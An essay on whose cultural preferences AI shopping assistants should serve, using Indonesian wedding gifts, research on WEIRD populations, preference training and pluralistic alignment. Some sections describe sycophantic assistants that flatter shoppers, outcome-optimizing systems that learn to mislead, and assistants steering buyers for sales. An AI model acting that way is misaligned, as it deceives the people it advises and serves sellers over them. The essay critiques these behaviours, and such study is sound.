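# Whose Preferences Should an AI Shopping Assistant Serve Across Cultures?

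## What it means for a shopping assistant to serve a population

An AI shopping assistant is a conversational system that advises people on what to buy or makes purchases for them. *What we lose when AI does our shopping* (2026), by the law professor Mark Bartholomew, describes systems that already search for products, compare prices across sellers, sift thousands of reviews and complete the order. People in almost every country can now consult one. They differ in how they choose, whom they ask first and what they count as a good purchase, and few shoppers spell any of this out. The assistant has to rely on default assumptions about whatever they leave unsaid, and any default will suit some populations better than others.

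### A wedding gift in Jakarta

An engineer in Jakarta might tell a shopping assistant, in English, that her cousin is getting married and ask what to give, without mentioning where she lives. An assistant that assumes American customs will send her to the couple's registry, a list of gifts they have chosen at a shop, and will suggest a decent pan or some bed linen if she can't find a registry.

That is sound advice in Ohio, but Indonesian couples don't usually have a registry and would rather have cash, according to a guide on the lifestyle site Honeycombers. A safe amount is 300,000 to 500,000 rupiah, very roughly 20 to 30 US dollars. Each envelope may have a number that matches one beside the guest's name in the guest book, so that the family can work out later who gave what. Expat.or.id, a site for foreigners living in Indonesia, translates a polite phrase that hosts use on invitations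 to discourage flowers and presents. The custom is so widespread that when a rumour of a tax on the envelopes went viral in July 2025, a minister had to deny it at the presidential palace, according to ANTARA's *Ministry clarifies wedding cash gifts are tax-free* (2025). The Japan Times (2023) describes cash as the long-standing wedding gift in Asia generally.

So an assistant that assumes Indonesian customs tells her to put cash in an envelope. This is a better answer, but it may still be wrong because customs vary within Indonesia. Manan, Permanasari and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Accounting*, studied wedding contributions in Pati, a regency of Central Java, where guests once brought rice, sugar or cooking oil and increasingly bring money. Hosts regard these gifts as a social debt that they must repay when the giver holds a celebration. The accounting is stricter on the island of Madura.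 Rizqiyah, Warsono and colleagues (2021), in *The phenomenon of bubu tradition in the cycle of time*, describe weddings in the village of Langkap at which one woman writes down each guest's cash while others weigh the rice and sugar and note the brand. Relatives bring groceries in bulk a day early. One of the ten informants gave the example of 50 kilos of rice, 10 of sugar, 10 of eggs and 10 litres of oil, which she would have to match exactly when the giver's child married.

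The engineer is a cousin, so if her family comes from a village like Langkap, the relatives may expect sacks of rice from her household. The Jakarta Post's *Uniquely yours* (2025), one writer's impression of her friends' weddings, describes garden receptions, shorter guest lists and souvenirs that reflect the couple's interests more than their families' standing. If the couple are young Jakarta professionals having a wedding like that, a thoughtfully chosen present might please them more than an envelope.

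The assistant can instead ask her, but it has to know what to ask. An assistant that knows only American weddings would ask about her budget and the couple's taste. In Langkap, the deciding question is what her cousin's family gave at the last wedding in her own family, and the assistant would have to know about the notebook to think of asking it. I would call asking the best of the three courses, except that the choice of questions also reflects a default.

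### Predicting people and respecting them

Saying that an assistant "models a population's psychology" conflates prediction with respect. Prediction means working out how people in that population will react to a suggestion, a price or a turn of phrase. Respect here means judging advice to them by what they value.

A salesman can do his job by predicting what will make customers buy, without judging whether they should. Suppose he sells gift hampers and knows from the Madura study that families keep records and that giving back less than one received brings social sanctions. He tells the engineer that most relatives take the larger hamper, and she takes it. He tells an American customer who likes to stand out that nobody else will be bringing this one. The usual commercial measures also don't account for whether the customer should buy. Bartholomew cites Mastercard's report that its assistant,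 Shopping Muse, produces conversion rates (the share of people browsing who go on to buy) 15 to 20 percent higher than traditional search. A sale raises that rate by the same amount whether the hamper was welcome or the buyer could not afford it.

An assistant that respects her values also has to predict how people will react, since an envelope is a good suggestion only if the cousin's family will take it as intended. But accurate prediction doesn't require respecting her values. A model could predict perfectly what Javanese wedding guests will do and still be useful mainly to people selling things to them, so evidence that a model predicts a culture well does not by itself show that it serves the people in it.

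Taking a population's values as the standard also differs from recommending whatever most of its members do. *Pemaknaan Tradisi Nyumbang*, Suryana's study of the giving custom in the community of Kalikebo, found that people valued the custom as solidarity and mutual help. It also found that the expected sums were high enough to push poor households into borrowing money and selling goods, and that people complained of feeling forced. A good forecaster would predict that these households will pay. It is much less clear whether an adviser who shares their values should tell them to, because those values give reasons both for and against paying.

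Outsiders' ideas of a good gift can mislead here too. Rizqiyah and colleagues describe guests who arrive in everyday clothes, hand unwrapped cash to the note-taker, collect some snacks and go home, having met their obligation. Bartholomew argues that choosing a gift means anticipating another person's preferences and putting effort into the search, and that handing the job to an autonomous system risks reducing the gift to a delivery. Many readers will agree, but an assistant that urged those guests to find something more personal would be applying somebody else's standard.

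### WEIRD shoppers

Psychologists have suspected before that an unstated default would turn out to be American. In *The weirdest people in the world?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) used the acronym WEIRD for people from Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic societies, and argued that behavioural scientists had been mistaking them for people in general. They cited a count of the research subjects in leading journals from six branches of psychology between 2003 and 2007. Americans made up 68 percent of the subjects, and 96 percent came from Western industrialized countries, which hold 12 percent of the world's population.

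A narrow sample can do harm because people differ across cultures and Westerners are often unusual. Henrich and colleagues reviewed comparative experiments and found Westerners at or near the extreme on many measures, with Americans often more extreme than other Westerners.

Several findings in their review bear on shopping. In a survey of six Western countries, only the Americans preferred a choice of 50 ice cream flavours to a choice of 10. In a 1999 experiment, Kim and Markus found that Koreans preferred the more common objects on offer, while Americans leaned towards the unusual ones. This fits a pooled analysis of conformity experiments from 17 societies, in which a participant hears several people give an obviously wrong answer before answering. The motive to go along with the group was weaker in Western societies than elsewhere. Telling shoppers that few people own a product may therefore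 attract some and put off others.

It also matters who makes the choice. European-American children worked longer and performed better at a task when they had made some trivial choices about it themselves. Asian-American children were just as motivated when someone they trusted had made the choices for them. In another pair of studies, Indians were less likely than Americans to choose according to their personal preferences. This last result should concern anyone building an assistant that learns a shopper's tastes from past purchases, because the method assumes that purchases express the buyer's tastes, and how far they do seems to vary from place to place.

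These are group averages, and most of the experiments are about twenty years old. Some of the gaps may reflect how participants in different places understood the task. Behavior also varies within countries. Americans without a college education conformed more than graduates did, and behaved more like the East Asian samples. Henrich and colleagues expect humans to share a great deal and take no position on what causes the differences. Their evidence supports the fairly modest claim that a default drawn from educated Americans is a poor guess about everybody else, but it doesn't show what the engineer in Jakarta wants.

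### How preferences get into an assistant

An AI assistant can steer a shopper toward American preferences without anyone at the company deciding that it should. An assistant acquires preferences in stages, and a later stage corrects an earlier one only on the points it covers.

A language model first learns from an enormous body of writing, much of it from the open web. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that an active minority of users writes most of the web, that WEIRD populations are over-represented among them, and that large web collections lean heavily towards English. Developers then filter out text they judge to be poor, which can narrow the range further. In one common method, they train a small model on Wikipedia, measure how well it predicts each new document, and discard the documents it predicts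 worst, so the remaining text resembles Wikipedia. This tends to remove minority dialects and smaller languages, and Javanese, the language of the Pati weddings, already makes up a minute fraction of a standard multilingual collection. The resulting training text covers registries far more than notebooks, which fits the finding by Atari, Xue and colleagues, in *Which Humans?*, that an earlier GPT model's survey answers most resembled those of WEIRD populations.

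Next come the people who rate answers. A developer shows them two replies to the same question, records which one they prefer, and trains the model towards the preferred kind. Many of these datasets rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score $r$ and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

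Each answer gets one score, regardless of who rates it. Suppose 100 raters compare two replies to the engineer's question. Eighty are used to registries and prefer the registry reply, while the other 20 prefer the envelope. The registry reply's fitted score is then higher by $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.4. Training that pushes towards higher scores will favour the registry for everyone who asks in those words, including the fifth of people for whom it is wrong. The raters might have voted differently if she had mentioned Jakarta, but her question didn't include that detail.

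The pools of raters can be small or unrepresentative. Ziems and colleagues mention one safety dataset that relied on 28 annotators, and a volunteer project with more than 13,000 contributors in which 89 percent of the annotators identified as male and the median age was 26. Raters also don't always apply their own values, since managers and clients often decide which values they should use. Some developers now recruit more widely. Meta's effort was an improvement, gathering preferences from 15,000 people, but it covered only five countries.

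The developer's written rules are another route. In methods such as Constitutional AI, the developer writes down principles, and a model judges answers against them instead of human raters. Ziems and colleagues observe that this shifts important decisions from the people who contribute data towards a more central authority. It could help the engineer if someone writes a rule telling the model to check where a wedding takes place before advising on gifts, but a handful of employees decide whether such a rule exists.

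Then the deployer, the company that offers the assistant to shoppers, adds its own instructions, usually as text the model receives before the conversation. These instructions may set the tone, name a country or limit recommendations to a catalogue. An assistant limited to a department store's catalogue, for example, cannot easily suggest cash as a gift.

The last stage uses whatever the assistant has about the shopper herself: her words, the language she writes in, and perhaps her location or a memory of earlier conversations. This is the only stage the engineer can influence much, and here it works against her because the one clue she gives, her English, points to the wrong population.

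### Who has a stake in the answer

The developer that trains the model wants deployers and shoppers in many countries to adopt it, and one set of defaults is cheaper to build and test than fifty. The deployer wants shoppers to come back, and may also earn money when they buy. The seller of the recommended goods wants the sale. The engineer wants to do right by her cousin at a price she can afford. One firm can be developer, deployer and seller, and it earns nothing if she gives cash in an envelope.

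The cousin never sees the conversation. Ziems and colleagues call such people indirect stakeholders, and in a place like Langkap their stake is money. One villager interviewed by Rizqiyah and colleagues gave 20,000 rupiah at a wedding in a wealthy woman's family and later received 100,000 from her. The villager now expects to give 100,000 when the woman's next child marries, if she can afford it. An assistant that persuades the engineer to give a more generous present may therefore leave the newlyweds owing more in return.

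There are several views about whose preferences the assistant should serve. One is that it should apply a single standard of good advice to everyone, so that the engineer gets the same advice as a shopper in Ohio in the same circumstances. Another is that it should follow the shopper's culture, and so start from the envelope. A third is that it should serve the individual shopper's own aims, even when they conflict with what her relatives expect. A fourth is that it should follow rules agreed on by the people its advice affects, including the cousin's family.

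A rule can combine local custom with individual intention, and Indonesian Muslims already have one like this for the money given in envelopes at weddings. Religious scholars have disagreed over whether the money is a gift or a debt. In *Envelopes for wedding gifts are counted as debt and not alms*, the charity Dompet Dhuafa reports a compromise in which local custom decides, unless someone's giving departs from the custom, in which case the giver's intention decides.

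## The case for one standard for every shopper

A universalist about shopping advice thinks that whatever makes a recommendation good in Ohio also makes it good in Jakarta. On this view, local customs matter as facts about the shopper's situation, like her budget or the size of her kitchen. An envelope suits the engineer's cousin because of how the cousin's family will receive it. An assistant that told the engineer something false, or hid something she needed to know, would fail her wherever she lived. Most universalists accept that recommendations will differ between shoppers, but they want all of them judged by the same test.

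### Competence within limits

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, defend this view for AI systems in general. They hardly mention shopping, although Phan works at Shopee, an online marketplace. They argue that developers should hold AI to a minimum standard of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and let it adapt to culture only above that minimum, rather than train it to match whatever preferences a population holds.

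The aim is competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, as judged against the user's goal. Kazeev and Phan would judge a business plan by whether the business proves viable, using a measure chosen in advance, and would give no credit for the client liking the plan. By the same standard, a shopping assistant would succeed if the pram fitted in the lift, or if the cousin's family were pleased.

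The other three commitments limit how the assistant may pursue that aim. Accuracy means that its claims match the world, and developers can test it by checking whether things the model calls 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. Honesty means that what the assistant tells people matches what its internal probabilities imply. Kazeev and Phan also count it as dishonest to seek approval by strategically leaving things out or sounding surer than the evidence allows. Lawfulness is mostly a list of things to refuse, such as fabricating evidence or helping with a bribe.

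They borrow the structure from constrained optimization. Let $a$ be a possible reply, $g$ the shopper's goal and $C(a, g)$ a measure of how well the reply serves that goal. The assistant should choose

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in F} C(a, g)$$

where $F$ contains only replies that are accurate, honest and lawful. Declining to answer always belongs to $F$, so the assistant always has a permissible option, but a refusal does nothing for the goal and Kazeev and Phan treat it as a last resort.

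A developer could instead give honesty a weight and add it to the score, as in $C(a, g) + \lambda H(a)$, but then a sufficiently helpful lie would outscore the truth. Suppose a father wants a toothbrush for a son who hates brushing. If the assistant claims that one model prevents all cavities, the boy may use it every night, and the weighted score may favour the claim. The constraint rules out the claim even if it would improve the boy's teeth. Kazeev and Phan chose a constraint for this reason. They expect a system that optimizes for outcomes to learn that people often do better when somebody flatters or misleads them.

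Universalists are less strict about salesmanship. They would let an assistant draft a sales pitch but not invent testimonials, because an assistant that scolded everyone who wanted a pitch would soon lose its users. They say the working standard should be higher than that of the surrounding society. This lets the standard vary with local habits, which is awkward for their position. They answer that external facts determine the direction in which the standard should move, while the strictness of enforcement is a compromise that developers can tighten over time.

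### Why purchases are poor evidence

Online shops learn mostly from revealed preferences, the preferences that people's behaviour implies. They treat a click, a purchase or a thumbs-up as evidence of what the shopper wants. Kazeev and Phan distrust this evidence even when it comes from the right population.

One reason is that people rate a reply higher when it confirms what they already think, even though most say they want accurate answers. Models trained on those ratings become sycophantic, agreeing with users who need correcting. Raters without expertise also tend to mistake length, fluency and confidence for quality. A shopper who has half decided on a camera she can't afford will probably prefer an assistant that praises her choice to one that tells her it is over her budget.

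People also give up longer-term plans for immediate rewards, and many digital products exploit this by removing anything that might slow the user down. A purchase made at midnight may therefore be poor evidence of what the buyer will want in the morning.

Some choices make sense only because the surroundings are bad. Kazeev and Phan cite a European survey in which 68 percent of respondents agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. Someone who uses a connection in such a place may be acting sensibly. An assistant that learned from thousands of such people would recommend connections to everyone, and so help keep the system going. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, earlier objected to revealed preferences on partly similar grounds: people prefer some things that harm them, they have preferences about how others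 should behave, and their preferences adapt to their circumstances.

The point about sycophancy applies to shopping almost unchanged. Kazeev and Phan's larger claim, that popular values can drive whole societies into dysfunction, applies less well. Their examples include the collapse of Norse Greenland, and taste in home furnishings doesn't threaten most societies. Their proposed replacement also brings preferences back in. An evaluator can judge a business plan by its accounts, but the outcome of buying a wedding present or a sofa is largely whether people are glad of it, so the evaluator has to ask them. Asking a month later is still better than counting the sale.

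### What may change from place to place

The floor leaves room for considerable adaptation. Many questions omit something that people nearby would take for granted. Kazeev and Phan give the example of a user who asks, without naming a country, whether a contract is enforceable. A shopper who asks whether she can return a kettle may leave out the same detail. They want the assistant to infer what is missing from location, language or earlier conversation, or ideally to ask, and not to treat American assumptions as neutral. They would also let it follow local conventions on dates, formality, holidays and diet, but not on imperial units, which they call "an offense against science and common sense".

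The assistant may also change the substance of its advice where values legitimately conflict, as with individualism and collectivism or direct and indirect speech. A conflict is legitimate if no external benchmark makes one side right and the assistant can take either side without going below the floor. Kazeev and Phan treat this adaptation as part of competence. In their view, career advice that assumes an individualist outlook in someone who doesn't have one is bad advice.

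So they would accept the envelope, once the assistant had asked where the wedding was. If her relatives expected sacks of rice but she wanted to give something more personal, the tradeoff would be legitimate, and the assistant should set out the reasonable options.

A popular falsehood is different. Many South Koreans grew up hearing that sleeping in a closed room with an electric fan on can suffocate you. Fans don't use up the air, but in 2006 the country's consumer protection agency listed asphyxiation by fans and air conditioners among common summer accidents, and shops sell fans with timers. Raters who believed the story would reward an assistant for repeating it. Under Kazeev and Phan's floor, the assistant may not tell a shopper in Seoul or Ohio that the timer could save her life.

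The assistant may still recommend the fan with the timer, for example when the shopper is buying for a grandmother who refuses to sleep near any other kind and so would only use that one. The accuracy constraint applies to what the assistant asserts, and a good recommendation takes other people's beliefs into account, whether or not they are true. The false belief matters more when the product is useless for the shopper's own goal. If a herbal tea does nothing for diabetes, its popularity in the neighbourhood is no reason to recommend it as a treatment. Kazeev and Phan allow a system to adapt its examples and tone to the local audience, but not to call an ineffective plan good because that audience likes it.

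### OpenAI's rule on localization

OpenAI's company policy draws a similar distinction. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) describes how the company adapts its models to particular countries. OpenAI wants them to speak local languages, respect local laws and reflect local norms, and it is testing a version of ChatGPT for Estonian students that draws on the local curriculum. Localization may change language or tone, but OpenAI does not allow it to change the "substance or balance of facts". If the law requires ChatGPT to omit something, the reply must tell the user what type of information is missing and why. Kazeev and Phan similarly recommend that developers who face such laws read the requirements as narrowly as they can and disclose their effect.

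This means ChatGPT can discuss the fan more gently with a shopper in Seoul than with one in Ohio, but it has to give both the same account of the danger. The word "balance" matters too, because an assistant could mislead a shopper with only true statements, for example by listing five advantages of a local brand and one of its foreign rival.

The commitment comes from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document describing how the company's models should behave. The *Model Spec* ranks rules by authority, from root rules that nobody can override to guidelines that context alone can override. Localization may override only the guidelines, except where the law requires more. OpenAI makes this commitment only for products it offers directly to consumers. It encourages companies that build on its models to do the same but doesn't require it. A shopper who uses the same model in a retailer's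 app therefore can't count on the commitment, although OpenAI's ban on using its models for manipulation covers every deployment.

On the day OpenAI published the policy, Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that the company was helping to build a separate ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates. One person who had worked on the project said the Emirates hoped it would take a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The details were still unsettled. Consumers there would keep the global version, with notices where local law blocked an answer.

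OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the red lines unchanged. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) mentions a new default on following relevant social norms. That default may matter more to shoppers than the rule about facts. An assistant that recommends an envelope in Jakarta and bed linen in Ohio changes the substance of its advice without changing any facts, and the February policy doesn't directly address that case.

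### Human rights and less WEIRD models

Universalists also worry about what else a model picks up as it moves away from Western values. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, tested this on five older models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama-3, the Chinese model Qwen, and BLOOM, which was trained on 46 languages. They gave each model multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey, which people in 66 countries had answered between 2017 and 2022. They ranked the countries by how closely their people's answers matched the model's, then compared that ranking with rankings of the countries on each part of the WEIRD acronym. A correlation of 1 would mean that the rankings matched exactly, with the model most resembling the most WEIRD countries, and 0 would mean no such pattern.

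The researchers measured human rights violations by having three models check every answer against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of the models judged that it breached an article. For example, Llama-3 and BLOOM agreed that "a man who cannot father children is not a real man", and GPT-3.5 and BLOOM agreed that a man should know where his wife or girlfriend is at all times. The researchers repeated the test with three regional charters, including the declaration of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

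| Model | Correlation with the Western dimension | Answers violating the Universal Declaration | Answers violating the ASEAN declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9% | 13.5% |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6% | 14.2% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that answers from less WEIRD models such as BLOOM and Qwen were more culturally varied but 2 to 4 percent more likely to violate human rights. These are percentage points above GPT-4's rate. Qwen's rate was 2.1 points higher and BLOOM's was 3.7 points higher, which are relative increases of about 18 and 31 percent.

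The comparison depends heavily on that baseline. GPT-3.5 is more Western than GPT-4, yet its rate of violating the Universal Declaration was only 0.1 points lower than Qwen's. Llama-3 is more Western than Qwen but did worse. Under the ASEAN declaration, the most Western of the five models had the highest rate of violations.

The gaps are also small compared with the uncertainty in the measurement. The parts of the survey that the researchers list contain 279 items, so if each counts once, the widest gap is about ten answers. When the researchers checked 150 judgments by hand, they found that the assessor models had got 9 percent wrong, more than twice the widest gap. Most of the errors were in cases that had also divided the human checkers, such as whether saying that one wouldn't want drug addicts as neighbours violates anyone's rights. The three assessors were GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM, so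 each helped to grade its own answers.

Some of the answers counted as violations describe abuses rather than endorse them. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running, and the assessors counted this against them under political rights. In some countries that answer would be correct, so a developer who trained a model to lower its score on this measure might make it less accurate.

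The study compares five models that differ in developer, size and training, so it can't show that cultural breadth causes violations. It also contains no questions about shopping. It still gives developers reason to check for discriminatory answers after broadening a model's training, because a model can become less Western without becoming fairer.

### Preferences that people have adapted

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum gave universalists a deeper reason to look past what people want. People who have long gone without something often stop wanting it, or stop noticing that they lack it. Sen cited a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but almost none of the widows did, although widows were generally more deprived. Sen took this as a sign that the widows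 had come to see bad health as normal. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum argued that a society owes everyone certain basic capabilities, including people who have learned not to ask for them.

Skin-lightening products are a hard case of this kind. Suppose the engineer's cousin asks an assistant for a cream to lighten her skin before the wedding. She has seen pale women in advertisements all her life, and her aunts have warned her that dark brides photograph badly. If lighter women around her get better jobs and treatment, she has a practical reason to want the cream, though she might never have wanted it without that discrimination.

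Gabriel warns that an AI system that responds only to preferences may act on data that reflects entrenched discrimination. An assistant trained on sales records would find strong demand for lightening creams among women like the cousin, and might suggest them to women who asked for a dry skin treatment. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form preferences partly through interacting with AI systems. If more women bought the cream after a year of such suggestions, no one could tell from the sales figures whether the assistant had created the extra demand or met demand that already existed.

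Kazeev and Phan's minimum standard deals with part of the problem. Some skin-lightening creams contain mercury, which can damage the kidneys. Accuracy and competence require a warning, and lawfulness rules out ordering a banned product. But a legal and reasonably safe cream that does what the label promises would pass all four tests. If recommending it is still wrong, the universalist needs a stricter standard that includes a commitment to equality, and must then explain to a grown woman who wants the cream why her preference shouldn't count.

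Many people would call that paternalism. The cousin knows her family and her prospects far better than the assistant does, and she is the one who faces discrimination for being darker. Refusing her the cream does nothing to reduce that discrimination and takes away one way of coping with it. Outsiders also tend to diagnose adapted preferences selectively. Few would question the autonomy of a bride in Ohio who books sunbed sessions, although sunbeds cause skin cancer. Anyone who believes in one standard has to ask whether the bride's preferences are adapted too.

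The universalist can reply that calling a preference adaptive doesn't give anyone the right to override it. Nussbaum's capabilities are opportunities, and she lets each person decide whether to use them. Kazeev and Phan forbid the assistant to deceive the cousin for her own good, but they let it choose what to emphasize and when to bring it up, as an honest clinician can. In a passage of the new Model Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI similarly warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may raise considerations that the user could regret missing, but it shouldn't treat its forecast of her eventual decision as if she had already made it.

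On this approach, the assistant would tell the cousin about mercury and what the cream can realistically do, then help her find a safe one if she still wants it. It would not bring up lightening with a bride who had asked about dry skin. The charge of paternalism is weakest in the bride's case, because she has expressed no wish for the assistant to override. But what the assistant emphasizes still influences shoppers, and the reply doesn't settle how many considerations a shopper should have to hear before she gets her cream.

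### Whether the floor is itself Western

Critics of a universal floor argue that accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness are a Western set of values, inherited from the Enlightenment and presented as neutral. In a shop, honesty seems the most open to this criticism. In many places a considerate sales assistant doesn't tell a customer that a dress looks terrible on her, and a polite refusal may never include the word "no". Kazeev and Phan can accommodate much of this, since they count indirectness as a legitimate difference. The assistant may tactfully steer the customer towards another dress, but it must not say that the first one suits her if it thinks otherwise.

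Kazeev and Phan concede that any defence of the floor comes out of some tradition, but reply that its origin matters less than what each commitment can be checked against. Accuracy can be checked against reality, competence against outcomes, honesty against the speaker's own beliefs, and lawfulness against whether rules apply predictably, so none of them depends on a poll. Gender roles, they say, have nothing external to be checked against, so a developer could learn them only by aggregating opinions. They also argue that nearly every goal needs these four things. For example, a man who wants to impress his neighbours and one who wants to honour his ancestors both need to know the real price.

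This argument is convincing about accuracy, since mercury damages kidneys in Jakarta just as it does in Ohio. Kazeev and Phan are less convincing when they add that the people who work on AI alignment have already accepted the commitments in practice. A critic who thinks those people are unrepresentative won't be reassured that they agree.

The floor also excludes less than they want it to. They insist that it should keep an AI system from endorsing domestic violence or caste segregation. Competence may cover violence, because its harms are measurable. But if views about gender and caste have no external benchmark, then by their own criterion many of those views would count as legitimate tradeoffs wherever the law allows them.

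Suppose a father asks for laptops for his son and daughter in a town where parents usually spend more on sons. An assistant could recommend the better laptop for the son without saying anything false or breaking any law. If the father's goal is to do what other parents do, the recommendation would even count as competent. To rule it out, Kazeev and Phan would need a fifth commitment, to equality, which they would have to defend separately. Zhou and colleagues' human-rights measure does include equality, but people dispute what counts as a violation.

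### Purchases a floor can settle

A floor works best on purchases where somebody is hiding or inventing something. The assistant shouldn't recommend a pram without mentioning that the maker has recalled it, pass off a counterfeit handbag as genuine, or write a fake review. Nor should it help the engineer choose a hamper for the official handling her building permit if the hamper is meant to speed the permit up. Kazeev and Phan would apply this last rule even where such presents are routine.

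In other cases the floor settles only part of the question. It would entitle the poor households in Kalikebo to a true account of what a loan for wedding gifts will cost them, but it does not settle whether they should take the loan.

Most everyday purchases are even more open. A shopper may want ten options or fifty, a common colour or a rare one, her mother's opinion or nobody's. Kazeev and Phan themselves say the floor permits far more than it rules out. At the cousin's wedding, the floor rules out none of the obvious presents, because cash, rice and bed linen are all honest gifts.

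## The case for following the shopper's culture

Pluralists about shopping advice accept that the assistant must tell the engineer the truth, but want it to do more than rule out dishonest gifts. They think how good a present is depends largely on what the people around her mean by giving it, so the assistant should start from those people's customs and values unless she tells it otherwise.

Kazeev and Phan would have the assistant serve the shopper's goal, which sounds like the pluralists' advice. The two sides disagree about shoppers who don't state a goal or state only part of one. The assistant has to fill in what's missing, and pluralists want it to draw on the shopper's own community.

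### What custom contributes

A black dress is a mourning dress only where people mourn in black. Custom also affects purchases that look like matters of private taste. Markus and Schwartz (2010), in *Does Choice Mean Freedom And Well-Being?*, argue that the meaning of choice is a cultural construction, and that too much choice can leave people paralysed by uncertainty. If they are right, an assistant that answers every request for a sofa with twelve options favours shoppers who see choosing as a way to express themselves and burdens those who want a relative to decide.

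The case for following the shopper's culture applies to some goods much more than others. A torch has to light wherever it is sold, but custom matters more for food, clothes, furniture and presents, and for how people choose them.

### Who has to explain themselves

A shopper in Ohio can type "a sofa for a small living room" and get a sensible answer. A shopper whose small living room has to seat fifteen relatives every Friday must explain that first, and may not realise she needs to until the assistant recommends a two-seater. Each explanation is short, but under a single default the same people have to give one every time. The objection is that this is unfair, even if everyone eventually gets good advice.

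Explaining doesn't always work, either. In *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026) describe tests they ran in 2021 on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose training data was over 93 percent English. When asked to summarise texts with strong cultural commitments, the model recast Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty and a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel as a case for immigration control. It better preserved the values in United Nations documents, which many countries had negotiated. A few chosen texts and a long-superseded model can't establish how often this happens now, but they illustrate how a model's default can override what a user has supplied.

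A worldwide default might also make people's purchases more alike. If assistants recommend the same kind of sofa everywhere, shops will stock more of it, and people who want another kind will find it harder to buy, whether or not they use an assistant. *Positive Alignment* (2026) states the general worry strongly: large AI systems cannot assume a single moral doctrine "without reproducing cultural hegemony at scale".

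The evidence for this is indirect. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) compared several language models with versions that developers had further trained to follow instructions or human preferences. It measured how far each model's survey answers were from those of people in Japan, the United States and Germany, on a scale where 0 means the answers were distributed identically. For Google's Gemma, the distance rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for Japan and from 0.36 to 0.52 for the United States. All six of the further-trained models moved further from all three countries, and their answers became less varied. The training seems to have made the answers narrower rather than more American. However, these were older models answering opinion questions, and chain stores were making living rooms alike long before chatbots existed.

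### Three ways to be pluralistic

A developer who gives up on a single default still has to decide what the assistant should do. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pluralism, which would lead to quite different replies. Suppose a 26-year-old woman has saved up for her first car. She likes a small hatchback, her parents want her to get a big saloon, and she asks the assistant which to buy.

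Under Overton pluralism, the assistant presents every reasonable answer to a question and leaves out the rest. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. An answer is reasonable if some inconclusive evidence supports it or if large parts of the population would agree with it. The assistant might tell the shopper that she could take the hatchback because she will be paying for it, take the saloon because the whole family will use it, or visit the showroom with her parents before deciding.

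Under steerable pluralism, the assistant adopts a perspective that somebody specifies. If a shopper says that in her family parents decide on large purchases, the assistant should reply on that basis and help her find a good saloon car.

Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population gives it:

$$P_{\text{model}}(y \mid x) \approx P_{\text{population}}(y \mid x)$$

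If 60 percent of people in a shopper's country would tell her to follow her parents, the assistant would give her that advice in 60 percent of its replies to her question.

This last kind of model is useful to a carmaker that wants to simulate a survey, but poorly suited to giving advice. The shopper will probably ask only once, so the advice she gets would depend on a random draw, and a friend in the same position could be told the opposite. Sorensen and colleagues add that such a model repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them.

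Overton pluralism suits advice until the shopper has shown where she stands, after which steering is a better fit. Sorensen and colleagues list advice-giving as a use for Overton pluralism because seeing several judgments encourages people to deliberate. But the replies are long, which is unhelpful for simple purchases such as bin bags, and if the developer misjudges which views are reasonable, the assistant will present a fringe view as a serious option. Steering requires someone to decide which perspectives to allow, and a perspective as broad as "Indonesian" can hide the differences among the people it describes. Following a shopper's culture often means steering towards a perspective she never stated, so how well it works depends on how accurately the assistant has guessed her views.

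A developer also has to say whose views count. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish between whole populations, countries or regions, and subgroups. Their example of why this matters also works for the car. Suppose 80 percent of older people and 20 percent of younger people favour the parents' choice, and the two groups are the same size. A model that reversed these figures would still match the national average of 50 percent, but it would misdescribe both groups.

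They also warn that a model told a country's name may change its answer only because it is exaggerating a stereotype, so testers should check whether the new answer is closer to what people there actually said. Wu and Bodhwani examined 70 works. Of those that met their criteria, only four tested whether a model covers the range of views people hold, and none of the four did so for a particular country or subgroup. A shopping assistant needs to be tested on the range of views within each group, because the reasonable answers about the car may differ between Jakarta and Ohio.

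### A level between humanity and the individual

Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, give two reasons why an assistant should consider culture instead of only learning about each shopper. Personalization takes a lot of data about each user, so it does badly with new ones. Individual preferences also can't settle questions that involve other people. For example, what a daughter owes her parents when she buys a car depends partly on what people around her expect of daughters. Using a single target for all humanity, on the other hand, hides systematic differences between populations.

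They therefore propose cultural communities as an intermediate level. An assistant should use information about a community as a "revisable prior", a starting estimate to be revised with evidence about the person. This estimate should never override values the user has expressed.

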